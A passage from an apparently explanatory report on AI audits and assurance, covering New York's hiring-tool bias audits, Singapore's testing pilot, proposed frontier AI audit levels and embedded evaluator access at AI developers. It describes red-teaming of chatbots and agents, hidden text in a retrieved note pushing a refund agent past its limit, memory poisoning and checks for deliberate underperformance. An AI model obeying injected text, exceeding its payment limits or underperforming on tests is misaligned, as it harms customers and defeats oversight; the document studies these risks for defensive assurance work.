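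If the confidential rule already existed when the software firm ran its tests, the firm would probably notice the vague explanations and could ask the model provider about them. If the provider added the rule a month after the tests, they would be out of date, and Annex XII would not clearly require the provider to tell the firm. The written agreement for high-risk systems could require notice of such changes and time to repeat the tests, but the Act does not require an agreement for the refund assistant.

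## New York City's hiring law: audits that employers must obtain

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, imposes duties only on the deployer, whereas the EU's AI Act gives each company in the supply chain its own duties. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. The law leaves out the vendors that build these tools mainly because the city has little power over software companies elsewhere.

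Suppose the bank with the refund assistant also hires call-centre staff in New York and uses a vendor's tool to pick which applicants to interview. The bank has to find an auditor, even though the vendor trained the model and may hold much of the data.

### The impact ratio

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the auditor must calculate. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. The impact ratio compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

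impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If 200 women and 200 men apply and the tool picks 60 women and 80 men, the selection rates are 30% and 40%. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

US federal agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on a group. The bank's tool, at 0.75, would fall below that threshold, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The bank could publish the result and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might then cite it in a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

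### The audited tool and the tool in use

This kind of audit has an advantage over a model test because, if the auditor uses the bank's own hiring records, the ratio measures how the live system treated real applicants under the bank's settings. In the formula B = f(M, S, C), the auditor observes B directly and doesn't need to see the configuration. However, the rules also allow audits that are much less closely connected to the employer's own use of the system.

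Some tools only score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor must calculate the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 104 of the 200 men and 96 of the 200 women score above it, the impact ratio for women is 0.92, which is close to parity. But the bank may interview only the top 40 applicants. If these are 28 men and 12 women, the ratio at the bank's cut-off is 0.43. The auditor may report this figure but doesn't have to.

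The rules also allow three sources of data.

| Data | When an employer may rely on it | What it shows about the bank's own use |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own records | When there are enough for a statistically significant audit | How the tool treated the bank's applicants in that period |
| Records pooled from several employers | If the employer contributes its own records or has never used the tool | Little if the bank's share is small, and nothing if it has no share |
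| Test data | If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit | Depends on how someone produced the data |

Pooling can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose the bank's own ratio is 0.75, and its 400 applicants are pooled with 5,000 women and 5,000 men who applied to other employers. If those employers select 40% of each sex, the combined ratio is 0.99, and the bank could publish that number.

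Even an audit of the bank's own records can combine results from several configurations. For example, the tool might have selected 40% of both women and men until the vendor updated it halfway through the year, and then 20% of women and 40% of men. With equal numbers of applicants in each half, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.75 for the year but 0.5 for the version now running. The rules require a new audit after a year, but not sooner, even if the vendor updates the model or the employer changes its cut-off.

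### What employers published

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all the audits under the law that they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, while the rest did not make the source clear. Some of the test data had little to do with hiring. In one case a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, and in another the data produced equal selection rates for every group.

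JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audit reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports seemed to share results from the same analyses. Pooling data across employers could explain this without any breach of the rules. But readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit included, so they could learn little about how that employer used the tool.

Most audits also lacked the sex or race of some applicants. If the bank's tool had assessed another 40 people of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate would be between 25% (60 of 240, if none of the 40 were selected) and 41.7% (100 of 240, if all were). With the men's rate still at 40%, the women's impact ratio would be between 0.63 and 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below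 0.8. That is an extreme case, because it assigns everyone with missing data to a single group. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

The researchers found it nearly impossible to trace how a tool's configuration changed over time. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a difference between a tool's 2023 and 2024 results came from a change in the tool. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before instead of adding new evidence. Employers and auditors also tended to post each new report at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the earlier report.

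### Getting data from vendors

The rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as one of the main practical obstacles, based on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. One auditor described vendors' cooperation as "key" and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from getting data they needed.

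Auditors who did get data had wide freedom in how they used it. One said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that would give "stellar results". Others reported that auditors often guessed applicants' sex or race from their names, although the rules forbid this. A client with no data on gender assumed an even split between men and women. The interviews don't establish how common such practices are, because the group was small and some auditors with published reports declined to take part.

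### Why so few reports appeared

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the required documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

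The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same tool, and only the one that gave its score the most weight would need an audit. Whether the law applies therefore depends on a part of the configuration that outsiders can't see. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing report might mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, is still looking for an auditor or is hiding a bad result. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent only to applicants.

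The best evidence on employers' reasons comes from the 26, out of 391, that replied to the researchers. Of these, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, which suggests that the law changed some behaviour without producing any reports. But few employers replied, and any that were knowingly breaking the law had little reason to.

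Some employers seem to have withheld unfavourable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told the researchers' colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, do not meet that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit could be rational, because the fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost far more. Other employers did publish unfavourable results. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled a year later, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8.

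Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. This probably explains more of the missing reports than deliberate withholding does, because an employer can fail to publish a report without knowingly breaking the law. It also makes breaches hard to prove, because finding out how much a company's recruiters rely on the tool requires access to the company.

### An agency that waited for complaints

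The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Applicants who never learn that a tool scored them have no reason to complain, and those who tried to complain might not have reached the department. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. On one call, the tester was told to send the complaint to the employer.

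The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review covered only employers that had made some visible effort to comply. It didn't examine how many of the employers that hadn't published audits should have done so.

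Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller concluded that the department could act on its own initiative but rarely did. They wrote for the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread breaches and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to use interviews, demonstrations of tools and reviews of system documentation. But it refused to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints.

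That refusal may not last. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over in early 2026 with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and has made algorithmic decision-making one of the department's priorities. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The city's one new law on these tools, the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a study of how they affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit rules.

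### Whether the deployer should have the duty

Giving employers part of the audit duty makes sense because only the employer knows its cut-off, how much weight its recruiters give the score, and whom it interviewed. An audit arranged by the vendor alone would miss all of this. But Local Law 144 makes poor use of that knowledge, because it lets the employer publish a ratio based on the median score instead of its own cut-off, and on other companies' applicants instead of its own.

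The employer would also struggle to meet the audit requirement alone, because it needs data from a vendor that the law does not oblige to help. The EU's AI Act will at least require the provider of a high-risk hiring system to give employers instructions that cover its accuracy and known limitations. Under the New York law, the employer decides whether it needs an audit, chooses the auditor and bears the legal risk if the result is bad, so it has a reason to look for a favourable result. A deployer that volunteers for testing, as in Singapore's assurance pilot, has much less reason to do so.

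Groves and colleagues suggest also putting audit duties on vendors or hiring platforms, and having a regulator keep all the reports in one place. Gerchick and colleagues would add the tool's version number and the dates of the data to each report. With both changes, the department could compare employers that use the same version of a tool and look into one whose results were unusually bad. It would still need that employer's own cut-off and selection rates to find out whether its settings were the cause.

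### From hiring scores to language models

A language model that ranks applicants could well fall under the law, because the rules cover scores, tags, recommendations and rankings. A model that writes a paragraph about each applicant for a recruiter to read might not, even if the paragraphs consistently favor men. The vendor might be able to turn the first product into the second by changing the system prompt.

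Impact ratios also need many comparable decisions with a clear outcome. If the bank knew which group each customer belonged to, it could calculate a ratio for the refund assistant by comparing how often customers in each group got their money back. But the ratio could still be 1 if the assistant wrongly refused half of all valid claims from every group. It could also leave out customers who gave up after the assistant invented a rule, since they might never have made a claim.

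Annual audits work especially poorly for systems that change often. If the software firm rewrote the refund assistant's prompt every week, a year of records would combine the results of 52 prompts. The auditor could separate them only if each record included the prompt version. Even then, a single week might contain too few refunds from smaller groups to give a reliable ratio.

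## Singapore's assurance pilot: testing applications with their deployers

New York required employers to obtain audits, and their auditors often struggled to get data from vendors. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot was voluntary and paired organisations that used generative AI with specialist firms that tested their applications. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025.

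According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 deployers and 16 testers took part in the pilot. These 33 organisations covered ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology, and about half were in Singapore. The rules required that an outside party test the application itself, not just the underlying model, and that the application be live or on its way to release. Nine applications were in full production, seven had a limited release and one was still in testing. Only five served people outside the organisation, and only three used a model to direct an agent's work. The bank's refund assistant, which deals with customers and can pay out money, would have been one of the riskier entries.

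### Access, test data and automated graders

Getting suitable test data was the most common problem, affecting 13 of the 17 applications. Public benchmarks helped with general risks such as toxic content, but they contain no questions about a company's internal documents. Testers therefore used historical records, wrote their own questions or generated artificial ones, usually with help from the deployer's experts.

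Even willing deployers could not always give testers full access. Confidentiality, privacy or security rules caused difficulties in five cases. Across the pilot, these difficulties included limits on access to test data, system prompts and the application itself. In four cases, testers lacked detailed records of what the application did between receiving a question and answering it.

Most tests used a few hundred cases, which is too few to rule out rare failures. An application that fails 1% of the time will still pass all of 300 independent tests about one time in 20. Catching a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that about 10,000 would be enough, but the chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is only about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000).

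There were too many answers for people to read, so testers used a language model as a judge for 13 or 14 of the applications (the report's table and text differ). They usually compared its verdicts with those of human experts. The comparison matters because scores with the same name can measure different things. A "faithfulness" score may measure whether the documents support an answer, or only whether they don't contradict it. If the refund assistant gave a 90-day deadline for claims and the bank's policy mentioned no deadline, the answer would fail the first test but pass the second.

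### An airport chatbot with retrieval

Changi Airport Group uses a chatbot to answer travellers' questions on topics such as check-in, transit and shops. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes the chatbot's four parts: a filter screens each question, a search module fetches airport information, a language model writes an answer, and a final check reviews the answer before the traveller sees it. The airport was concerned about harmful content, false information and over-refusal, where the chatbot declines questions it could answer from its documents.

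PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, attacked a private staging copy of the live service with about 27,000 prompts in six categories, including hate and illegal activities. Its software revised the prompts during the test. A language model scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

Guardrails AI simulated more ordinary travellers. It used another copy of the service, with a snapshot of the live documents, and generated about 100 conversations on each topic. One automated judge split each reply into claims and checked whether the snapshot supported each one. Two others checked for toxic language and over-refusal. Guardrails AI refined the judges over three or four rounds to match criteria it had discussed with the airport, and its staff reviewed a sample of the verdicts.

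These tests included the filters and documents, so they reflected what travellers get much better than a test of the model alone would. But the judge that checked for false information treated the airport's documents as true. If the documents listed a closed shop as open, AskMax could repeat the mistake and pass. The same method would miss the bank's outdated fee schedule, so someone would have to check the documents separately.

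PRISM Eval planned to measure a baseline, have the airport improve AskMax and then test it again. The foundation published no scores and described no improvements, so readers can't tell whether AskMax became safer. There is also no accepted threshold for judging such scores. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with bare language models, but the foundation cautions that these differ considerably from a chatbot with retrieval. PRISM Eval also built its attack software mainly to test models, and the foundation recommends adding attacks designed for complete chatbots.

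### A fact-checker with tools

CheckMate, a volunteer group, runs a WhatsApp service for checking suspicious messages. A user forwards a text, image or link to an agent, which can search the web, open pages and scan links for malicious content. The agent keeps choosing among these tools until it is confident in its verdict, then drafts a report that the service condenses into a short note.

AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) describes how Advai, a British testing firm, tested the agent for four risks: errors in normal use, scam messages subtly changed to fool it, attacks that stop the service from responding, and harmful output. Advai ran three rounds of tests. It began with 450 prompts from existing collections, including its own. Its experts then wrote 386 prompts to look for new kinds of failure. Finally, a language model produced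 380 variations on the experts' prompts, and Advai sent many of these more than once, making 1,112 queries.

CheckMate resisted a variety of attacks, according to the case study because of both the application's design and the choice of model. The service reviews inputs and outputs separately, restricts what each can contain, involves people in the evaluation and handles one message at a time instead of a conversation. Existing test collections did not predict its robustness well, because its system prompt and review steps changed how the model behaved. This agrees with the experiments on scaffolding, but the foundation published no attack success rates to show how strong the resistance was.

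Advai scored only CheckMate's inputs and outputs, and did not test each model and tool separately. A correct verdict could therefore hide a broken link scanner if a web search exposed the same scam. Advai kept traces of the runs, and knowing how the agent passed work between steps helped Advai refine its attacks. It labelled each test with the type of input, the objective, the experiment, the run and the repeat. The label had no field for the version of CheckMate's prompt or model, so anyone using the results later would need another record to find out which configuration Advai had tested.

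### Finding the faulty component

A test at Changi General Hospital found that an application can make the right recommendation from wrong facts. The application reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracts eight facts, such as the number of polyps, and recommends follow-up under US guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe compared the application's output for about 100 anonymised reports with expert-approved facts and recommendations. SoftServe also turned the guidelines into a program to check whether each recommendation followed from the extracted facts.

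Sometimes the application extracted a fact incorrectly but the recommendation was still right, so testing only the recommendation would have missed the error. This can happen because several findings can lead to the same recommendation. A wrong polyp count may make no difference for one patient but delay an examination for another.

IMDA used the pilot and feedback from more than 60 companies to write voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). In July 2026, Singapore AISI published an adapted version of the method. Evaluators choose the relevant risks, build a realistic copy of the system, test the whole application and, if it underperforms, use logs and component tests to find out why. The copy should include any stored history that could influence behaviour, and its tools should return what the real ones would. For agents,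 the guidance also recommends comparing what the agent did with what it claims to have done, which would catch an agent that paid a refund after refusing it in writing.

The bank could use this method to find a leak that customers never see. For example, the refund assistant might look up the bank's policy through another company's search service and sometimes include the customer's account number in the search. The customer would still get the €35 back and a reply with no private data in it.

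1. The tester copies the live prompt, filters, memory and tool connections, but replaces the payment system with a simulator. An invented customer gets a unique account number.
2. The tester runs 200 refund conversations and reads the final replies. All are correct, and none contains the account number.
3. The tester searches the logged tool calls for the number and finds it in 30 of the searches. The leak therefore happens during tool use, where a filter on the final reply can't stop it.
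4. The tester examines the components. The account tool returns the customer's whole record when the assistant needs only the fees. With the number removed from that record, the model writes clean searches. The filter accepts a leaking search because its rules cover only replies to customers.
5. The software firm limits what the account tool returns and extends the filter to tool calls. The tester then repeats all 200 conversations, because the stricter filter might block legitimate searches and cause the assistant to reject valid claims.

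Someone posing as a customer could complete only the second step. The other steps require the software firm's cooperation, because the tester needs a copy of the system, its logs and the ability to run its components separately. Testing the components only in isolation could miss the leak, because each might work as its maker intended and the leak might appear only when the firm connected them.

### The Sandbox and systems with memory

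The pilot continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's database entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 13 case studies for 2026, including a hiring agent, a retail chatbot and a chatbot for children.

Another of the 13 is a legal search service, LawNet AI. Its owner, the Singapore Academy of Law, wanted to know whether the service would reveal its system prompt, and whether its answers were correct, complete and consistent. Resaro, which tested the service, warns in *Grounding Legal Research* that general-purpose test data can miss errors that a lawyer would notice immediately, because newer decisions can replace older case law.

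Earlybird's accounting agents read invoices and bank statements, classify each transaction and match payments to entries in the accounts. If they recognise a pattern from earlier work, they reuse the previous result instead of repeating the analysis, so one bad entry in memory could cause the same mistake many times. Knovel Engineering tested the agents with about 100 documents, including some it had altered to mislead them, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting*.

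The agents performed reliably on ordinary and slightly degraded documents, and the effects of isolated malicious documents did not spread to later work. The foundation reports that the agents' memory was comparatively difficult to manipulate because financial inputs are highly structured, so Knovel needed more sophisticated attacks. It concludes that layered checks and human oversight are important, but does not report whether any of the attacks corrupted the memory. The work took Knovel 25 days and Earlybird three. A copy of such a system becomes outdated even without any edits, because the live agents keep adding to their memory.

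### What volunteers can keep closed

One pilot test was close to a model-level evaluation. It covered a wealth-management institution's assistant, which searched internal documents for investment information. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* (2025), the assessment excluded the assistant's prompts and documents for data protection reasons. The tester, LatticeFlow AI, supplied its own data and concentrated on the core model. Its bias tests did not directly reflect how staff would use the assistant. The case study warns that small configuration changes can significantly affect results, so these findings may not hold for the assistant with its real documents.

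IMDA and the foundation did not seek access to any test results. That probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it also meant the government could not learn from the pilot which applications were safe. A financial regulator could learn a lot from the published case studies about how to test the refund assistant, but very little about whether a participating bank's application worked well. The participants were probably better prepared than most, since a company that expected bad results could stay out.

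Each deployer and tester chose their own risks, questions and graders, so even published scores would be hard to compare. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports that the same model could pass or fail tests for invented information depending on the structure of the prompt and the subject. Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and adversarial testing, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. A standard could help testers sample cases and report failures more consistently, but a hospital and an airport would still need different questions.

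Test copies can also differ from the live service. Changi General Hospital slightly changed its application's prompt so that SoftServe's scripts could read the eight facts. That was a sensible way to test the components, but SoftServe didn't test the original prompt. Someone would have to run the original prompt on the same reports to find out whether the change affected accuracy. For the refund assistant, comparing hashes of the prompts and documents could confirm that the test copy matched the live service on a particular day.

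### Checking the process as well as the product

The pilot's rules limited it to technical testing, so it did not examine whether companies followed good procedures. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose examining both. They describe auditing as focused on outcomes, usually done after deployment, and more punitive than assurance. Assurance, as they define it, also covers how people build and run a system, can begin during development, and aims to improve the system.

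Their prototype has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for everyone involved, a rubric for rating the system and the work behind it against good practice, and a template for the final report. The researchers tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They also interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the method was usable in both settings and could identify problems particular to each system. But they applied the method themselves, and they acknowledge that it needs larger and longer studies. They did not test whether better procedures lead to better systems.

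For the refund assistant, the assessor might learn from interviews that any engineer at the software firm can edit the live prompt without approval. Testers could run thousands of conversations without discovering this, even though it affects how long their results stay valid. But staff may describe an approval procedure they don't follow, so the assessor would need to compare their answers with the firm's record of who changed the prompt and who approved each change.

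## Frontier AI audits that look beyond the tested model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Each audit would cover the whole company, whereas Singapore's testers examined one application at a time. The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. An auditor would check whether a developer's statements about safety and security are true. The auditor would also use unpublished information from the developer to judge its systems and practices against laws, industry standards and the developer's own policies.

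The paper has 48 authors, some of whom work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These authors have an interest in more auditing, but the paper's description of outside evaluation at the end of 2025 is hard to dispute. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access through an API, and their assessments were one-off. Companies often updated a system without giving evaluators the access they needed to assess it again.

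### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can examine one part of a company properly and still reach a wrong conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer may also run preview builds for partners, special versions for large customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Someone who checked only Grok's public replies on X in late January 2026 would have missed that the Grok chatbot was still producing sexualised images of real people.

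*Configuration drift* occurs when a change in settings makes a finding out of date even though the model is the same. The relevant settings the paper lists include prompts, filters, routing, retrieval sources, tools and memory, as well as less obvious ones such as rate limits, the thresholds that trigger a monitoring alert, and routing rules that apply only to some users or at some times of day. The term also covers cases where an auditor tests a staging copy without establishing that it matches the live service, so the finding may have been wrong about the product from the start.

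Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may contribute to the same harm when an agent divides the work into a long series of tool calls. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. A regulator that tests only the model could therefore be too strict or too lenient.

The last error is a *boundary mismatch* in security. A company may protect its public API well but leave its stored weights or training servers exposed. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters, so tests of those filters would no longer matter.

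To avoid these errors, auditors would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and systems. A company's chip usage records could reveal a large training run or an internal deployment that nobody had mentioned. Interviews could reveal that staff routinely skip a step in the release procedure.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026 that assumed early investment.

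| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; a switch for the safety filters; some internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attacks; interviews with key staff | Available, with early pilots complete |
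| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; the ability to remove every safeguard; records of decisions and incidents | Repeats of the company's own tests; extensive attacks; checks for deliberate underperformance; statistical model signatures | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything about all models, including training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 |
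| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; deployment configurations; facilities at short notice | Hardware attestation; unannounced inspections; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests through the API produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on evidence it gathered itself, but still assumes that its samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 auditor should detect most concealment. An AAL-4 audit is meant to convince even a party that expects cheating, such as a rival government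 checking compliance with a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Brundage and colleagues regard that review as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

### Matching the audited system to the live one

AAL-2 is the first level at which an auditor could check for itself whether the system it tested was the one the company was running. The auditor would use a statistical model signature, which identifies a model from patterns in its answers.

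A signature, like the statistical tests of APIs, could reveal a different model but might easily miss a higher refund limit. An AAL-2 auditor would therefore also have to compare the tested prompts, filters and tool permissions with those on the production servers. The proposal says auditors should verify the configuration as well as the model, but is less specific about how they would do so at this level.

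At AAL-3, automated monitoring would check for changes between inspections. At AAL-4, auditors could inspect deployment configurations and use hardware attestation. They would need evidence about all of a developer's infrastructure that was reliable even if the developer was trying to cheat.

Auditors might review governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor settings continuously. Their certificate would name the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the system, and would define which changes are material. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed the change.

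The main difficulty is deciding which changes are material. Financial auditors use monetary thresholds, but changes to an AI system have no agreed equivalent. The certificate might rarely be valid if every edit suspended it, and customers would learn to ignore the warnings.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Srivastava (2026) gives a more detailed answer in *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), a proposal for deciding whether an organisation should deploy a particular configured system. Under its Evidence Validity Register, each test result counts as evidence about one named configuration for a limited time.

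Every record in the register states what the evidence is meant to support and which versions of the model, prompt, tools, documents and other components the tester used. It has a review date and may also have a firm expiry date. It also lists the components the evidence depends on and classes each as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the default effect depends on its class and the size of the change.

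| Size of change | Peripheral dependency | Relevant dependency | Critical dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | No effect | No effect | Review |
| Minor | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Major | Review | Retest | Invalid |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until someone repeats the test, though it can support the existing permission until a set deadline. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to "unresolved", which R-BED never treats as safe. Permission to run the system cannot outlast the firm expiry date of any evidence it depends on.

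Srivastava, an independent researcher, says that most of the method's ingredients are standard practice and that nobody has tested whether it improves decisions. The paper's only worked example is an invented refund agent. Text hidden in a retrieved note causes the agent to attempt a refund above its limit in three of 20 tests. The developers then add a check on the server, outside the model's control. The hidden text still triggers attempts, but none of 60 forced attempts results in a payment. Because that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, the example ends with a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests.

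### When the refund assistant gets a new tool

Suppose an assessor approves the bank's refund assistant in March. Its three tools read accounts, issue refunds of up to €50 and open a case for staff. In May the software firm adds a fourth tool, which credits up to €25 to customers who complain about a delay, without changing the model or the other tools. The firm records a major change to the set of tools, and the register shows these results.

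| Evidence from March | Dependence on the set of tools | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| In 60 forced attempts, no customer received more than €50 without staff approval | Critical | Invalid |
| The assistant correctly decided 300 test claims about duplicate fees | Relevant | Retest |
| The fee schedule in the document index was current | Peripheral | Review |
| Staff caught deliberate errors in the cases they received | None; depends on staff procedures | No effect |

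The evidence on the €50 limit is invalid because the bank's server checks refunds but not credits. A customer could get a €50 refund and a €25 credit, €75 in total, without staff approval. The bank could leave the new tool off while the software firm sets a single limit on refunds and credits combined. The tester would then repeat the 60 attempts using both tools. The test claims also need repeating, because the assistant might now offer an annoyed customer a credit instead of the refund they are owed. The staff test does not need repeating, so the register saves some work.

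These results depend on how the assessor described the dependencies in March. If the record for the €50 limit had named only the refund tool, adding a different tool would not have affected that record, because the register acts only on declared dependencies. Since a record cannot name a component that did not exist when it was written, the assessor has to tie the evidence to the complete list of tools.

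The firm could also avoid a retest by calling a change small. For example, it might record the change from "duplicate" to "disputed" in the prompt as a patch. If the evidence listed the prompt as relevant but not critical, the table would give "no effect". Several patches could also have a large combined effect, which the register does not model. The assessor could reduce both risks by treating every prompt change as at least minor and limiting how many changes may accumulate.

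The register also works only if someone reports changes. Software could report them automatically by comparing hashes of the live prompt and tool list with hashes of the approved versions.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have recently given outside assessors access to information that they do not publish. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but evaluators could examine this information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*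 (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

METR published two reports on 5 November. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data, so an outsider could hardly have made the same assessment.

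This access looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. However, both reports are about AI speeding up Anthropic's own research. They were not designed to determine whether a product customers use has the same prompt and filters as the system Anthropic tested.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. They will have access to a handful of models and those models' unedited reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents. The list does not include the prompts, filters or routing rules of live products. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish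 what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions.

Transluce's staff will also see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish results about it. The public will therefore get findings only about released models, even if the internal model is riskier. Portfolio blindness could then affect readers even though the assessors avoided it.

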